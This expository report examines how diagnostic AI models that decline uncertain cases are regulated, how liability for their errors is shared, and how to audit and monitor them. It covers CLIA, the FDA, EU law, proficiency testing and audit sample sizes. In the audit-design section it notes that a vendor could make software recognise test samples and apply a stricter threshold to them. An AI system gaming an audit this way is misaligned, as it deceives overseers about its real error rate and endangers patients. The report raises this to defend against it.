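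Under CLIA, the laboratory director is responsible for the laboratory's overall operation, including the accuracy of the results it reports. Directors remain responsible for work they delegate, and the rules make no exception for results released by software. One person may direct up to five laboratories and only has to visit each once every six months, so the director responsible for a model's abstention threshold may rarely be on site.

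A laboratory must verify the accuracy, precision, reportable range and reference interval of an FDA-cleared or approved test system before using it. If the laboratory modifies the system, it must establish the performance itself, which takes more evidence. Lowering a manufacturer's threshold arguably counts as a modification. A laboratory that discovers a wrong result must promptly tell whoever ordered the test and issue a corrected report.

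The manufacturer answers to the FDA for the design, labelling and performance of its device, and must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. Since 2016, some software that gives doctors recommendations has not counted as a device under US law, provided that the doctors can review the basis for the recommendations themselves. This exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals from a laboratory instrument.

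FDA approval can also protect the manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route to market, unless the manufacturer broke federal requirements. AutoPap, the machine that clears cervical smears, received premarket approval. A woman whose cancer was missed on a slide AutoPap cleared would therefore find it hard to sue the manufacturer, and might have a claim only against the laboratory.

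Clinicians are responsible for ordering the right test, interpreting the result alongside everything else they know about the patient, and following it up. A clinician who sees a normal glucose result for a confused, sweating patient on insulin should doubt it. But clinicians can't review a result that a model has withheld, and they usually don't know how close a released result came to the threshold.

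### The ruling on laboratory-developed tests

Many laboratories also use tests they designed themselves, known as laboratory-developed tests. The FDA long maintained that these tests were medical devices but mostly chose not to enforce its device rules against them. In May 2024, it issued a final rule (FDA, 2024) that would have phased in enforcement over four years.

The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), a trade group, had argued that such tests are services, not products. ACLA (2024) contrasted them with pacemakers, stents and test kits, and pointed out that laboratories don't manufacture or package a test in the way the device rules assume. ACLA and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), a professional society, each sued. A federal court in Texas combined the cases, so the decision has two names, *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA* and *Association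 for Molecular Pathology v. FDA*.

The court struck down the rule on 31 March 2025. It reasoned that the legal definition of a device covers physical articles, while a laboratory-developed test is a professional service. It also reasoned that Congress had created a separate system for laboratories in CLIA. The FDA did not appeal and withdrew the rule that September.

A company that sells diagnostic software to laboratories still has to comply with the FDA's device rules. The rules are less clear for a laboratory that writes its own model. The laboratory could argue that the model is part of its testing service, and the FDA could reply that Congress has treated some software as a device since 2016. If the laboratory is right, CLIA alone governs the model, and the laboratory's director decides how much evidence is enough.

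### What the government asked in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a request for information (91 FR 43586) about updating the CLIA regulations, most of which date from 1992. The request imposed no new duties. The agencies took comments until 14 September and may use them to write new rules.

Point 6 concerns AI in the interpretation of results. Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026) reports that CMS had received several inquiries about which steps after the measurement count as part of testing. The agencies ask what part software, including AI, plays in interpreting "histopathology slides or results". They also ask how laboratories verify that software, with examples that include image quality, computers, monitors and the AI itself, and whether CLIA should address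 automation, cloud analytics and AI in high-complexity testing. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Tying Together* (2026), a blog post on digital pathology, adds that point 6 covers genetic sequencing, tissue matching and predictions of how patients will respond to drugs.

The question about monitors and image quality is sensible for a model that abstains, because a change of scanner alone made Olsson and colleagues' prostate system exceed its chosen error rate. A laboratory that verified only the model would have missed this.

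Point 7 is about "data-only facilities", which analyse data or images but may never handle a specimen. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that some of these facilities may be manufacturers of medical device software, and that people have asked whether they need a CLIA certificate. CLIA already allows several laboratories to share the work on one specimen. The agencies want to know what data-only facilities do to produce a result, to help decide whether the same approach should apply to them.

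Suppose a laboratory scans a cervical smear and sends the image to a company, whose model returns "negative". If the company needs a certificate, it also needs a qualified director, who would be responsible for the threshold. Otherwise, the laboratory's director is responsible for a threshold that the company may control and could change overnight. In 2024, a workgroup of the government's laboratory advisory committee favoured separate certificates where one laboratory does the physical work and another interprets the data, but suggested that an employee who analyses data at home could work under their laboratory's certificate (CLIAC, 2024).

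According to Discoveries in Health Policy, CMS had taken a different position in a payment proposal published two weeks before the request, treating computational pathology as something other than a clinical laboratory service. If CMS kept to that view, it would be hard to explain why a company that only analyses images should need a laboratory certificate.

The request also asks when laboratories test specimens that fail their acceptance criteria, and what warnings they give doctors. Of the questions these commentators report, this is the closest to abstention. They mention no question about how often an AI interpretation may be wrong, or when software should leave a case to a person.

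### Professional bodies reply

The College of American Pathologists wants CLIA to stay neutral about technology and to leave AI under pathologists' control. Its *CLIA’s future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026) states that AI systems "cannot provide a medical diagnosis" or be responsible for decisions about patients. It also warns that laboratories can't adequately validate or monitor a system if the vendor withholds essential information as proprietary.

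The first point is already the law on responsibility, since a court can't hold software liable. But it doesn't describe well how laboratories use AutoPap, which clears some slides without human review. A pathologist can supervise such a machine by checking samples of its work, but doesn't interpret each slide.

CAP's complaint about secrecy is partly right. A laboratory can measure coverage and selective risk on its own cases without knowing how a model works, as long as it can see which cases the model declines. But it can't choose a better threshold if the vendor hides the confidence scores. It also needs to know what patients the model was trained on, whether the test cases were among them, and when the vendor changes the model. CAP asks for pathologist oversight and opposes new burdens on laboratories, but a laboratory can do little to make a vendor disclose this information except refuse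 to buy the model.

The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), which represents laboratory scientists, similarly recommended that AI tools remain subject to the same expertise, quality systems, validation and monitoring as traditional testing (ADLM, 2026). In an earlier letter to the FDA, ADLM argued that any AI tool able to influence a result or its interpretation should undergo an evaluation comparable to the one CLIA requires for an FDA-authorised test.

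One part of that evaluation, the reportable range, works much like an abstention rule, because a laboratory can't report a reading outside the range as an exact figure. An equivalent for AI would specify the patients, scanners and specimen types on which the laboratory has tested the model, and the model would decline all others. That would deal with novel cases but not ambiguous ones, because a model can be uncertain about a patient well inside the tested range. The existing standards don't specify how much uncertainty is too much, so applying them to AI would leave that question open too.

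AMP wants CLIA to require proof of clinical validity, meaning evidence that a test's result corresponds to the patient's actual condition. In its reply, AMP maintains that CLIA alone governs laboratory-developed tests and cites the Texas ruling. AMP (2026) lists acceptable kinds of evidence, from clinical trials and patient registries to published literature and individual case histories. A case history can show that a test was useful once, but not how often it is wrong. AMP doesn't propose a minimum accuracy for all tests, and emphasises that validation depends on the test, the specimen and the clinical use.

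Sundling, a physician who submitted her own comment, argued for thorough regulation of AI in laboratories. She also wanted CMS to close gaps in the oversight of laboratory-developed tests and to bring back the advisory committee.

### A bill in Congress and a change for directors

Representative Neal Dunn, a physician, introduced the Enhancing CLIA Act (H.R. 8890) on 19 May 2026. MLO's *Laboratory-developed tests…continued* presents it as a response to the Texas ruling. The bill would write into law that laboratory-developed tests come under CLIA, and would require "reasonable assurance" that they are analytically and clinically valid. It covers analyses of a patient's digital laboratory data, including some that run on outside software, so it could cover a model that reads slides or estimates blood values.

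Under the bill, laboratories would have to report serious test errors, and the government could investigate a doubtful test and stop its use. Outside validation would be optional. ASCP's *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026) says the bill would also create a public database of how these tests perform.

The database could be useful for judging models that abstain if laboratories had to publish coverage, the share of cases a model answers, along with accuracy. Otherwise, a model that is 99% accurate on the easiest tenth of cases could look better than one that is 98% accurate on all of them. Error reports would include wrong results that a model released but not harm to patients from delays after it declined. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first.

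CMS has moved to relax the qualifications for laboratory directors. Its 2023 rule was the first change to CLIA's personnel standards since 1992, and the proposal for it drew more than 20,000 comments, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Implements Major Updates to Lab Personnel Requirements*. Later guidance cut the training or experience that a director with a doctoral degree needs for high-complexity testing from four years to two, according to CAP's *CMS Eases Lab Personnel Rules With New Guidance*. By October 2026, CMS had also proposed to stop requiring board certification for doctoral scientists who direct high-complexity laboratories. ADLM (2026) strongly opposes this proposal.

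Since CLIA leaves release criteria to the director, the proposal would lower the qualifications of the people who choose abstention thresholds without giving them more guidance. Certification is an imperfect safeguard, because an excellent clinical chemist may know little about machine learning. But it gives some assurance that the director understands bias, imprecision and validation, which are most of what the job requires.

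### Custom and reasonable care

Courts have generally held that patients can't sue under CLIA, so an injured patient has to bring a claim under state law, usually for negligence. The patient must show that the laboratory owed a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of care, and that this caused the injury.

In ordinary negligence cases, following the custom of one's trade helps but isn't a complete defence. The best-known example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats had no working radios to receive weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

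Courts have traditionally treated doctors differently, letting the profession's own custom define the standard of care. Washington's supreme court departed from this rule in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), though few other courts followed it. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affects about one in 25,000 people of that age. The court still found two ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a patient, because the test was cheap and harmless and she had lost much of her sight.

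The law has since moved somewhat closer to reasonable care. In May 2024, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of the law of medical malpractice. Under the restatement, the standard is the care that similar practitioners would regard as competent in the circumstances. Customary practice remains important evidence, but a jury may sometimes find that the custom falls short. A restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it, so the standard still depends on the state. Courts may also treat a pathologist's misreading as malpractice and a labelling mistake as ordinary negligence.

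The choice between a custom-based standard and a standard of reasonable care matters because laboratories have barely developed a custom for setting AI thresholds, and some of their existing habits would be hard to justify. The hospital in Shanghai, for example, set its autoverification limits by workload. If most laboratories did the same, a custom-based standard would protect them, but under a standard of reasonable care a patient could argue that the whole profession had put its workload ahead of safety.

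Meeting a regulatory minimum is not normally a complete defence. The American Law Institute's general restatement of negligence law treats compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but allows a jury to find that the defendant should have done more. Breaking a safety rule hurts a defendant more than meeting one helps. A laboratory that relied on the proficiency testing limits would have a particularly weak defence, because CMS has said they are not suitable as accuracy goals.

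### A wrong glucose just above the threshold

Imagine a laboratory that uses a model to estimate glucose from a patient's other test results. The laboratory releases an estimate if the error has at least a 95% chance of being within the federal limit. For one patient on insulin, the model estimates 72 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 3 mg/dL. The limit at this level is 6 mg/dL, so the chance of being within it is 95.4%, and the laboratory releases the estimate. The true value is 64 mg/dL. The doctor leaves the insulin dose unchanged, and the patient has a seizure that night.

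The wrong result doesn't prove negligence. If the model is well calibrated, about one in 22 estimates with this confidence will be off by more than the limit. The court would ask whether it was reasonable to release such estimates, given what the laboratory knew at the time.

Learned Hand proposed a test for this in a 1947 case about another barge. A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if

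B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Here the precaution is to decline. Dividing both sides by L gives P > B/L, which is Chow's rule when a correct answer costs nothing.

Suppose an error beyond the limit does $2,000 of harm on average, with most such errors doing none and a few doing a great deal. Releasing this estimate then has an expected cost of about $90. If the patient's blood is already in the laboratory and a direct measurement costs $5, the laboratory should have taken one, and its threshold should have been 99.75% instead of 95%. If the patient is at home and a measurement requires a $100 trip to a clinic, a threshold of 95% is right. A laboratory that released the same wrong estimate at the same confidence in both cases would therefore be negligent only in the first.

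Juries don't usually do this calculation, and nobody knows the average harm in exact dollars. But a laboratory that had written down its estimates could explain how it chose its threshold, while one that had kept the vendor's default would have to explain why it never asked whether that setting suited its patients.

How close an estimate was to the threshold matters most for causation. The patient has to show that a reasonable laboratory would have withheld this particular result. If the estimate was at 95.4%, a threshold of 96% would have stopped it. If it was at 99.9%, the patient would have to argue for a threshold that withheld nearly every result, or find some other fault. The patient also has to show that declining would probably have prevented the injury. A direct glucose measurement almost certainly would have prevented it, but a second reader of a difficult biopsy might have made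 the same mistake as the model.

Who is liable depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who is most likely to be liable |
|---|---|
| The threshold was too low for this use | The laboratory |
| The model's stated confidence was wrong from the start | The manufacturer, and the laboratory if a local check would have revealed it |
| A new reagent lot shifted the estimates and nobody checked | The laboratory |
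| The vendor changed the model without telling the laboratory | The vendor |
| The patient's symptoms contradicted the result and the doctor ignored them | The doctor, perhaps with one of the others |
| Nothing: the threshold was reasonable and this was one of the expected errors | Probably nobody |

If a laboratory sets a reasonable threshold and the model still gives a wrong answer that harms a patient, the patient bears the loss. Any threshold below 100% lets some wrong answers through, and negligence law doesn't compensate people for harm from risks that were reasonable to take.

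### The European rules

In the European Union, a diagnostic model may have to comply with two laws. One is the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which has applied since May 2022 and covers tests and the software that interprets them. Manufacturers have to demonstrate analytical performance, such as bias and precision, and clinical performance, such as sensitivity and specificity. Transitional rules let older products stay on the market until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029, with the earliest deadline for the riskiest tests.

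In the EU, hospital laboratories may make tests for their own use under lighter rules. One condition is that they comply with ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, or with equivalent national rules. From the end of 2030, they will also have to justify why no product on the market meets their patients' needs. The EU therefore treats these tests as devices but exempts them from many requirements, while the Texas court held that they aren't devices.

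The other law is the AI Act of 2024. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess under the product rules. This includes most commercial diagnostic software. A model that a hospital laboratory builds for itself seems not to be high-risk under that wording, since no outside body has to assess it.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't specify that level. Manufacturers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and explain how they measured it. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard its output and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. These duties do not yet bind any laboratory's model. As passed, the Act applied them to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed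 delaying them until as late as August 2028, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from direct application of most of them.

A revised EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, that manufacturers place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. This may help a patient harmed by a badly calibrated model. It's less certain to help the patient in the table's last row, because a model whose error rate matches the one in its instructions may not be defective.

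### How close any rule comes to a threshold

None of these laws and standards sets a confidence level below which a laboratory's model must decline. A few either require someone to set one or regulate something similar.

The wording of the AI Act comes closest to requiring an abstention rule. Manufacturers must test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A manufacturer could meet this requirement by setting a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage, but it could also set a single figure for overall accuracy and have no abstention rule.

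Under ISO 15189, which is closer to daily practice, a laboratory that releases results automatically has to specify and approve the criteria, make sure staff understand them, and be able to suspend automatic release quickly. The laboratory can choose its own criteria if it can show that they work as intended.

The FDA lets AutoPap clear at most 25% of slides, which limits its coverage but not its error rate. The EU has written an error rate into law for HIV screening tests, where the stakes are high. Its common specifications require a correct negative result for at least 99.5% of samples from uninfected blood donors, which allows one false positive in 200. The manufacturer chooses the signal level at which a sample counts as positive.

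## Auditing a model that is allowed to decline

A limit on wrong answers protects patients only if somebody checks that a model stays within it. Clinical laboratories already undergo outside checks through proficiency testing. ADLM's policy report *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* recommends that professional societies, regulators and accreditors work together to develop similar programs for healthcare AI. The recommendation doesn't specify how to grade a case that the model declines, and the current rules for laboratories don't handle such cases well.

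### How proficiency testing treats a missing answer

Under the CLIA regulations in the eCFR, a laboratory that returns no results can avoid a score of zero only if it suspended patient testing, reported the suspension before the deadline, and took part in the previous two testing events.

When a laboratory can't run a proficiency test, its grade can depend on whether it reports the problem. WSLH PT's *Follow-Up and Troubleshooting Table* (2025), from a testing provider in Wisconsin, lists a score of 100% for a laboratory that enters an exception code because it couldn't run the test, and 0% for one that sends nothing. In both cases, the laboratory should test the samples later and compare its results with the expected ones. The University of Toledo's *Proficiency Test Protocol* gives a broken instrument and missing reagents as examples of why a laboratory might be "unable to analyze" a sample.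 A model that declines a sample while working as intended fits neither example.

Laboratories must also handle test samples as they handle patients' samples. If a model passes a difficult sample to a technologist, the technologist measures it and the laboratory submits that result. The program then grades the model and the technologist together, which is what matters to patients but reveals little about the model. If the laboratory normally refers such cases to another laboratory, federal regulations (eCFR) require it to stop before referring the test sample, so it may submit no result.

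The samples are another problem. Processed serum comes without a medical history, so a model that relies on a patient's earlier results has nothing to compare it with. The serum may also look unlike any patient's blood, and a model that declines unfamiliar samples would then be right to decline it.

Programs also tend to remove the samples that a model should decline. They replace any that arrive in unacceptable condition. MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing* explains that if contamination keeps participants from reaching the required consensus on a sample, they all pass with 100%.

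CLIA requires individual readers to be tested in one field, cervical smears. Each reader must examine a set of ten test slides every year and score at least 90%. The rule applies to people, so it doesn't cover a machine that clears slides.

### Why coverage and selective risk belong together

Suppose a testing program sends five samples and requires acceptable results on at least four, and a model answers 75% of samples and is never wrong when it does. If a declined sample counts as a miss, this model fails 37% of its testing events. If it counts as correct, a model that declines everything passes every time. Leaving declined samples out of the score would let a model pass by answering one easy sample.

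The next table compares two invented models on 800 routine and 200 difficult cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on routine cases | 8 of 800 | 16 of 800 |
| Wrong on difficult cases, if it answers them | 40 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Difficult cases declined | none | all |
| **Coverage** | 100% | 80% |
| **Selective risk** | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| **Selective risk at 80% coverage** | 1.0% | 2.0% |

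Model B is worse on both kinds of case, but its selective risk is less than half of model A's because it declines all the difficult cases. If model A also declined them, it would make half as many mistakes as model B.

An audit needs a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage, both set in advance, and a test set with enough difficult cases. It should also record what people do with the cases the model declines, since the mistakes people make on those cases reach patients too.

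### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a laboratory wants to show that fewer than 1% of its released answers are wrong. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n released cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, a model with an error rate of 1% should have at most a 5% chance of getting through without an error:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

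The laboratory therefore needs 299 released cases with no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 cases. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the same number.

If the audit allows one error, the chance of passing has a second term, for the n different cases in which the error could occur:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

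| Errors allowed | Released cases for a 1% limit | Released cases for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

Allowing one error increases the required number of cases by 58%. The laboratory has to choose the row before it starts the audit. If it plans for 299 cases but extends the audit to 473 when it finds an error, a model with an error rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

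Allowing one error is often better than allowing none, because a zero-error audit fails many good models. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers, a tenth of a 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299 cases. If the audit uses 473 cases and allows one error, the model's chance of failing drops to 8%.

These counts include only released cases, so at 60% coverage the laboratory must submit about 500 cases to get 299 answers. Even if the model never declined, ordinary proficiency testing, with 15 samples a year for most tests, would take 20 years to supply 299 answers. A perfect score on the ten-slide smear test is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

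### A workable design

Before auditing a model that estimates glucose, for example, the laboratory writes down what counts as an error (more than 8% or 6 mg/dL, whichever is larger), a maximum selective risk of 1% and a minimum coverage of 60%. It also freezes the model version and the threshold. Chatrath and colleagues likewise freeze their rule for human review before they test it on new cases.

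If one error is allowed and coverage is 60%, the outside body has to submit about 790 ordinary cases. Coverage is much easier to measure than the rate of a rare error, and that many cases are enough to estimate it to within about 3.4 percentage points.

The audit should also include samples that ought to be declined. The outside body could dilute blood with a known amount of saline, or attach one patient's results to another patient's history. Any answer the model releases for such a sample counts as a failure, even if the analyser measured the contents of the tube perfectly. If the model declines all 59 such samples in a test, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the model declines more than 95% of samples with the same faults. CAP already sends out some specimens with special interferences or difficult distinctions, but doesn't grade them. The medical record audits that Chatrath and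 colleagues use give credit for declining appropriately, with separate verdicts for missing data and for medically ambiguous cases.

Test samples work best when nobody recognises them. Proficiency samples usually arrive in a marked box, and staff may take extra care with them. A vendor could also program its software to recognise a testing program's samples and apply a stricter threshold to them. To prevent this, the outside body could create fictitious patients with plausible histories and add a few to each day's work. One person at the laboratory would need to know which patients were fictitious, to keep them out of bills and medical records. CLIA requires whoever tests a proficiency sample to attest that they handled it routinely, but they could sign after the results were in, so that the form wouldn't identify the sample during testing.

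Outside samples only approximate a laboratory's own patients, so staff should also check a random selection of released estimates by measuring glucose directly from the same tube. Checking four estimates a day would reach 299 in 75 days. If staff reviewed only the least confident estimates, they would miss confident mistakes. A smaller random sample of declined cases would show whether the threshold is too strict, if the software saves the answers it withholds.

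The laboratory should report the results separately for each analyser and patient group. Suppose it fully checks 10,000 released estimates and finds 19 errors among 9,500 from one analyser and 25 among 500 from another. The overall error rate is 0.44%, well within a 1% limit, but the second analyser's rate is 5%. Separate reports require more cases. With five patient groups and two analysers, the laboratory needs 299 cases for each of the ten combinations to show that every error rate is below 1%. If a group has only 30 cases, an error-free audit rules out only rates above about 10%.

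### Monitoring after launch

A model that passes an audit can still get worse when reagents, equipment or patients change. Li and Plebani recommend monitoring more than overall accuracy, including most of the signals below.

| Signal | When the laboratory can see it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: averages, missing values | The same day | A change in how the inputs relate to the true value |
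| Coverage | The same day | A bias that leaves the model's confidence unchanged |
| Overrides by staff | Within days | Mistakes that staff don't notice |
| Calibration | After direct measurement of a random sample | Problems in small groups |

Laboratories can monitor a model's inputs by adapting a method they already use on analysers, tracking the moving average of patients' results. The average can shift because of an error or because the patient mix has changed, for example when a clinic closes for a holiday. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe newer versions that adjust for differences in patient mix. In a study of six tumour markers, a neural network detected errors after an average of 62% fewer affected results than the traditional method, at the same target rate of false alarms.

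Coverage, the share of cases the model answers, is easy to chart. If a model normally answers 80% of 500 cases a day, the daily figure has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points from chance alone, so a day below 75% or above 85% deserves investigation. A rise can be as worrying as a fall, because a model that suddenly declines fewer cases may have become overconfident. Similarly, fewer overrides may mean either a better model or less attentive staff.

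To check calibration, staff compare the model's stated confidence with the results of the random review. If 300 reviewed estimates have an average stated confidence of 97%, about 9 should be wrong. Eighteen or more errors would be at least three standard deviations above that, too many to attribute to chance.

Detecting a bias takes far fewer cases than verifying a low error rate. In the earlier example, a new reagent lot raised a model's glucose estimates by 3 mg/dL without affecting its confidence, so coverage would not change. But if the differences between estimate and measurement normally have an SD of 3.6 mg/dL, the average of 30 differences has a standard error of 0.66 mg/dL. A shift of 3 mg/dL would be easy to detect, and a laboratory could make those 30 comparisons before putting the new lot into use.

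The laboratory's next step depends on the cause. A new threshold makes sense if the model still ranks cases well but its probabilities have drifted, or if the requirement has changed because the allowable error is tighter or the model is now used in intensive care. If a reagent lot has biased the estimates, a higher threshold won't help, and the laboratory should correct the inputs or stop releasing estimates.

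Li and Plebani call for performance to be reassessed whenever the threshold changes, the model is retrained, or data reach the model in a different way. Some of the old evidence can still be used after the threshold is raised, because the laboratory was already sampling from the range of estimates it would still release, but lowering the threshold releases estimates from a range the audit never covered.

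### The traceability dossier

An auditor needs to know which model produced an answer and under what settings. Li and Plebani propose a digital "traceability dossier" for this purpose. It would record the model's intended use, the origin of its data, its software versions, its validation and every later change. For the laboratory data that go into the model, it would also list the test, unit, measuring method, analyser and the analyser's calibration status.

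*When Should a Model Decline?* distinguishes three uses of machine learning, each of which needs different evidence. The last column of the table adds what an audit could count as a mistake.

| Use | Example | Evidence | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Estimating a concentration from a spectrum | Bias, imprecision, uncertainty, agreement with the reference system | An estimate outside the allowable error |
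| Interpreting | Judging from blood counts whether a patient lacks iron | Clinical validity, external validation, calibration, effect on decisions | A wrong diagnosis |
| Supporting operations | Flagging a mislabelled tube | Performance in the local workflow, false alerts, missed events, procedures for overrides and updates | A missed fault or a false alarm |

Allowable error applies directly only to the first use. A model that estimates glucose from other blood tests is hard to classify because it works from existing results, as interpretive models do, but reports a quantity. Requiring both kinds of evidence would be safest.

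Li and Plebani want developers to state the acceptable level of risk before they build a model, and they list thresholds among the settings that can change its output. For a model that abstains, the dossier should also record who chose the threshold and why, the coverage and selective risk they expected, and where declined cases go. A complete dossier can still describe a bad model, and Li and Plebani acknowledge that documentation can't replace external validation or local checks and that their framework doesn't establish whether a model is clinically useful.

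### What accreditors require now

CAP accredits laboratories against detailed checklists, which it updates every year. When it released the 2025 edition in December 2025, CAP (2025) highlighted changes on digital pathology, remote data review, and samples that patients collect themselves. No checklist in the full list from CAP (2025) is devoted to AI, although some cover laboratory computer systems and digital image analysis.

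The most relevant addition is GEN.20315 Risk Management, a requirement that laboratories identify, control and monitor risks in advance. Newitt (2026), in *2025 checklist*, reports that CAP has classed it as "phase zero", meaning CAP is only collecting data and a laboratory doesn't yet need to comply to be accredited. An adviser to CAP says a simple approach is acceptable, such as daily staff meetings where people raise possible problems. Such a meeting could alert staff that a new scanner is arriving next week, but it can't establish that a model's error rate is below 1%.

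The 2025 edition also contains a disclaimer about AI. In Path News Network's *ALL vs. CLL* (2025), an episode of CAP's podcast, a CAP official explains that it forbids people to use AI to manipulate the checklists, because they are CAP's intellectual property. It is not a rule for laboratories' models. Another change described in the episode is more useful for auditing. Laboratories must now include digital pathology in their quality management, with items to monitor such as scanning failures and differences between readings on glass and on screen. A model can't give an answer on a slide that fails to scan, so laboratories that count these failures already have part of the data they need to measure coverage.

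### Cost, true values, small laboratories and secrecy

At the $5 assumed earlier for a direct glucose measurement, auditing 299 cases costs about $1,500 and auditing 2,995 costs about $15,000. If three pathologists spend five minutes each on a biopsy, 299 biopsies take about 75 hours of their combined time. ADLM warns that payment systems that pay for AI's output but not for its oversight may favour rapid deployment over responsible use. The expense depends on the limit a laboratory claims, so one that can't afford 2,995 cases can audit to a 1% limit and tell doctors that this is the limit it has verified.

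For smears and biopsies, the true answer is hard to obtain. Samples with deliberately introduced faults help, because the auditor knows what is wrong with them. For other samples, auditors can use a panel's verdict, as long as they report how often its members disagreed and don't claim an error rate lower than the panel's. Direct measurements contain errors too, so staff should repeat a measurement before they count an error against the model.

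Small laboratories may never release enough answers for an audit. If they pooled their cases, 20 laboratories with 150 released answers each would have 3,000. A pooled result could hide a badly adjusted analyser at one laboratory, but each laboratory could check for bias with 30 comparisons of its own. The program would need independent true values, because the usual comparison with a peer group would not work. WSLH PT lists a score of 100% when a peer group is too small to grade, which typically means fewer than ten laboratories. A larger group would be no better if every member ran the same model, because they would all share its mistakes.

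An auditor can test a model even if the vendor keeps its workings secret, but needs the version number, notice of every update and, ideally, the confidence score for each case. ADLM accepts that transparency doesn't require disclosing every technical detail. A laboratory can require the information an auditor needs in the purchase contract. It should also keep the audit cases and their answers from the vendor, who could otherwise train the next version on them.
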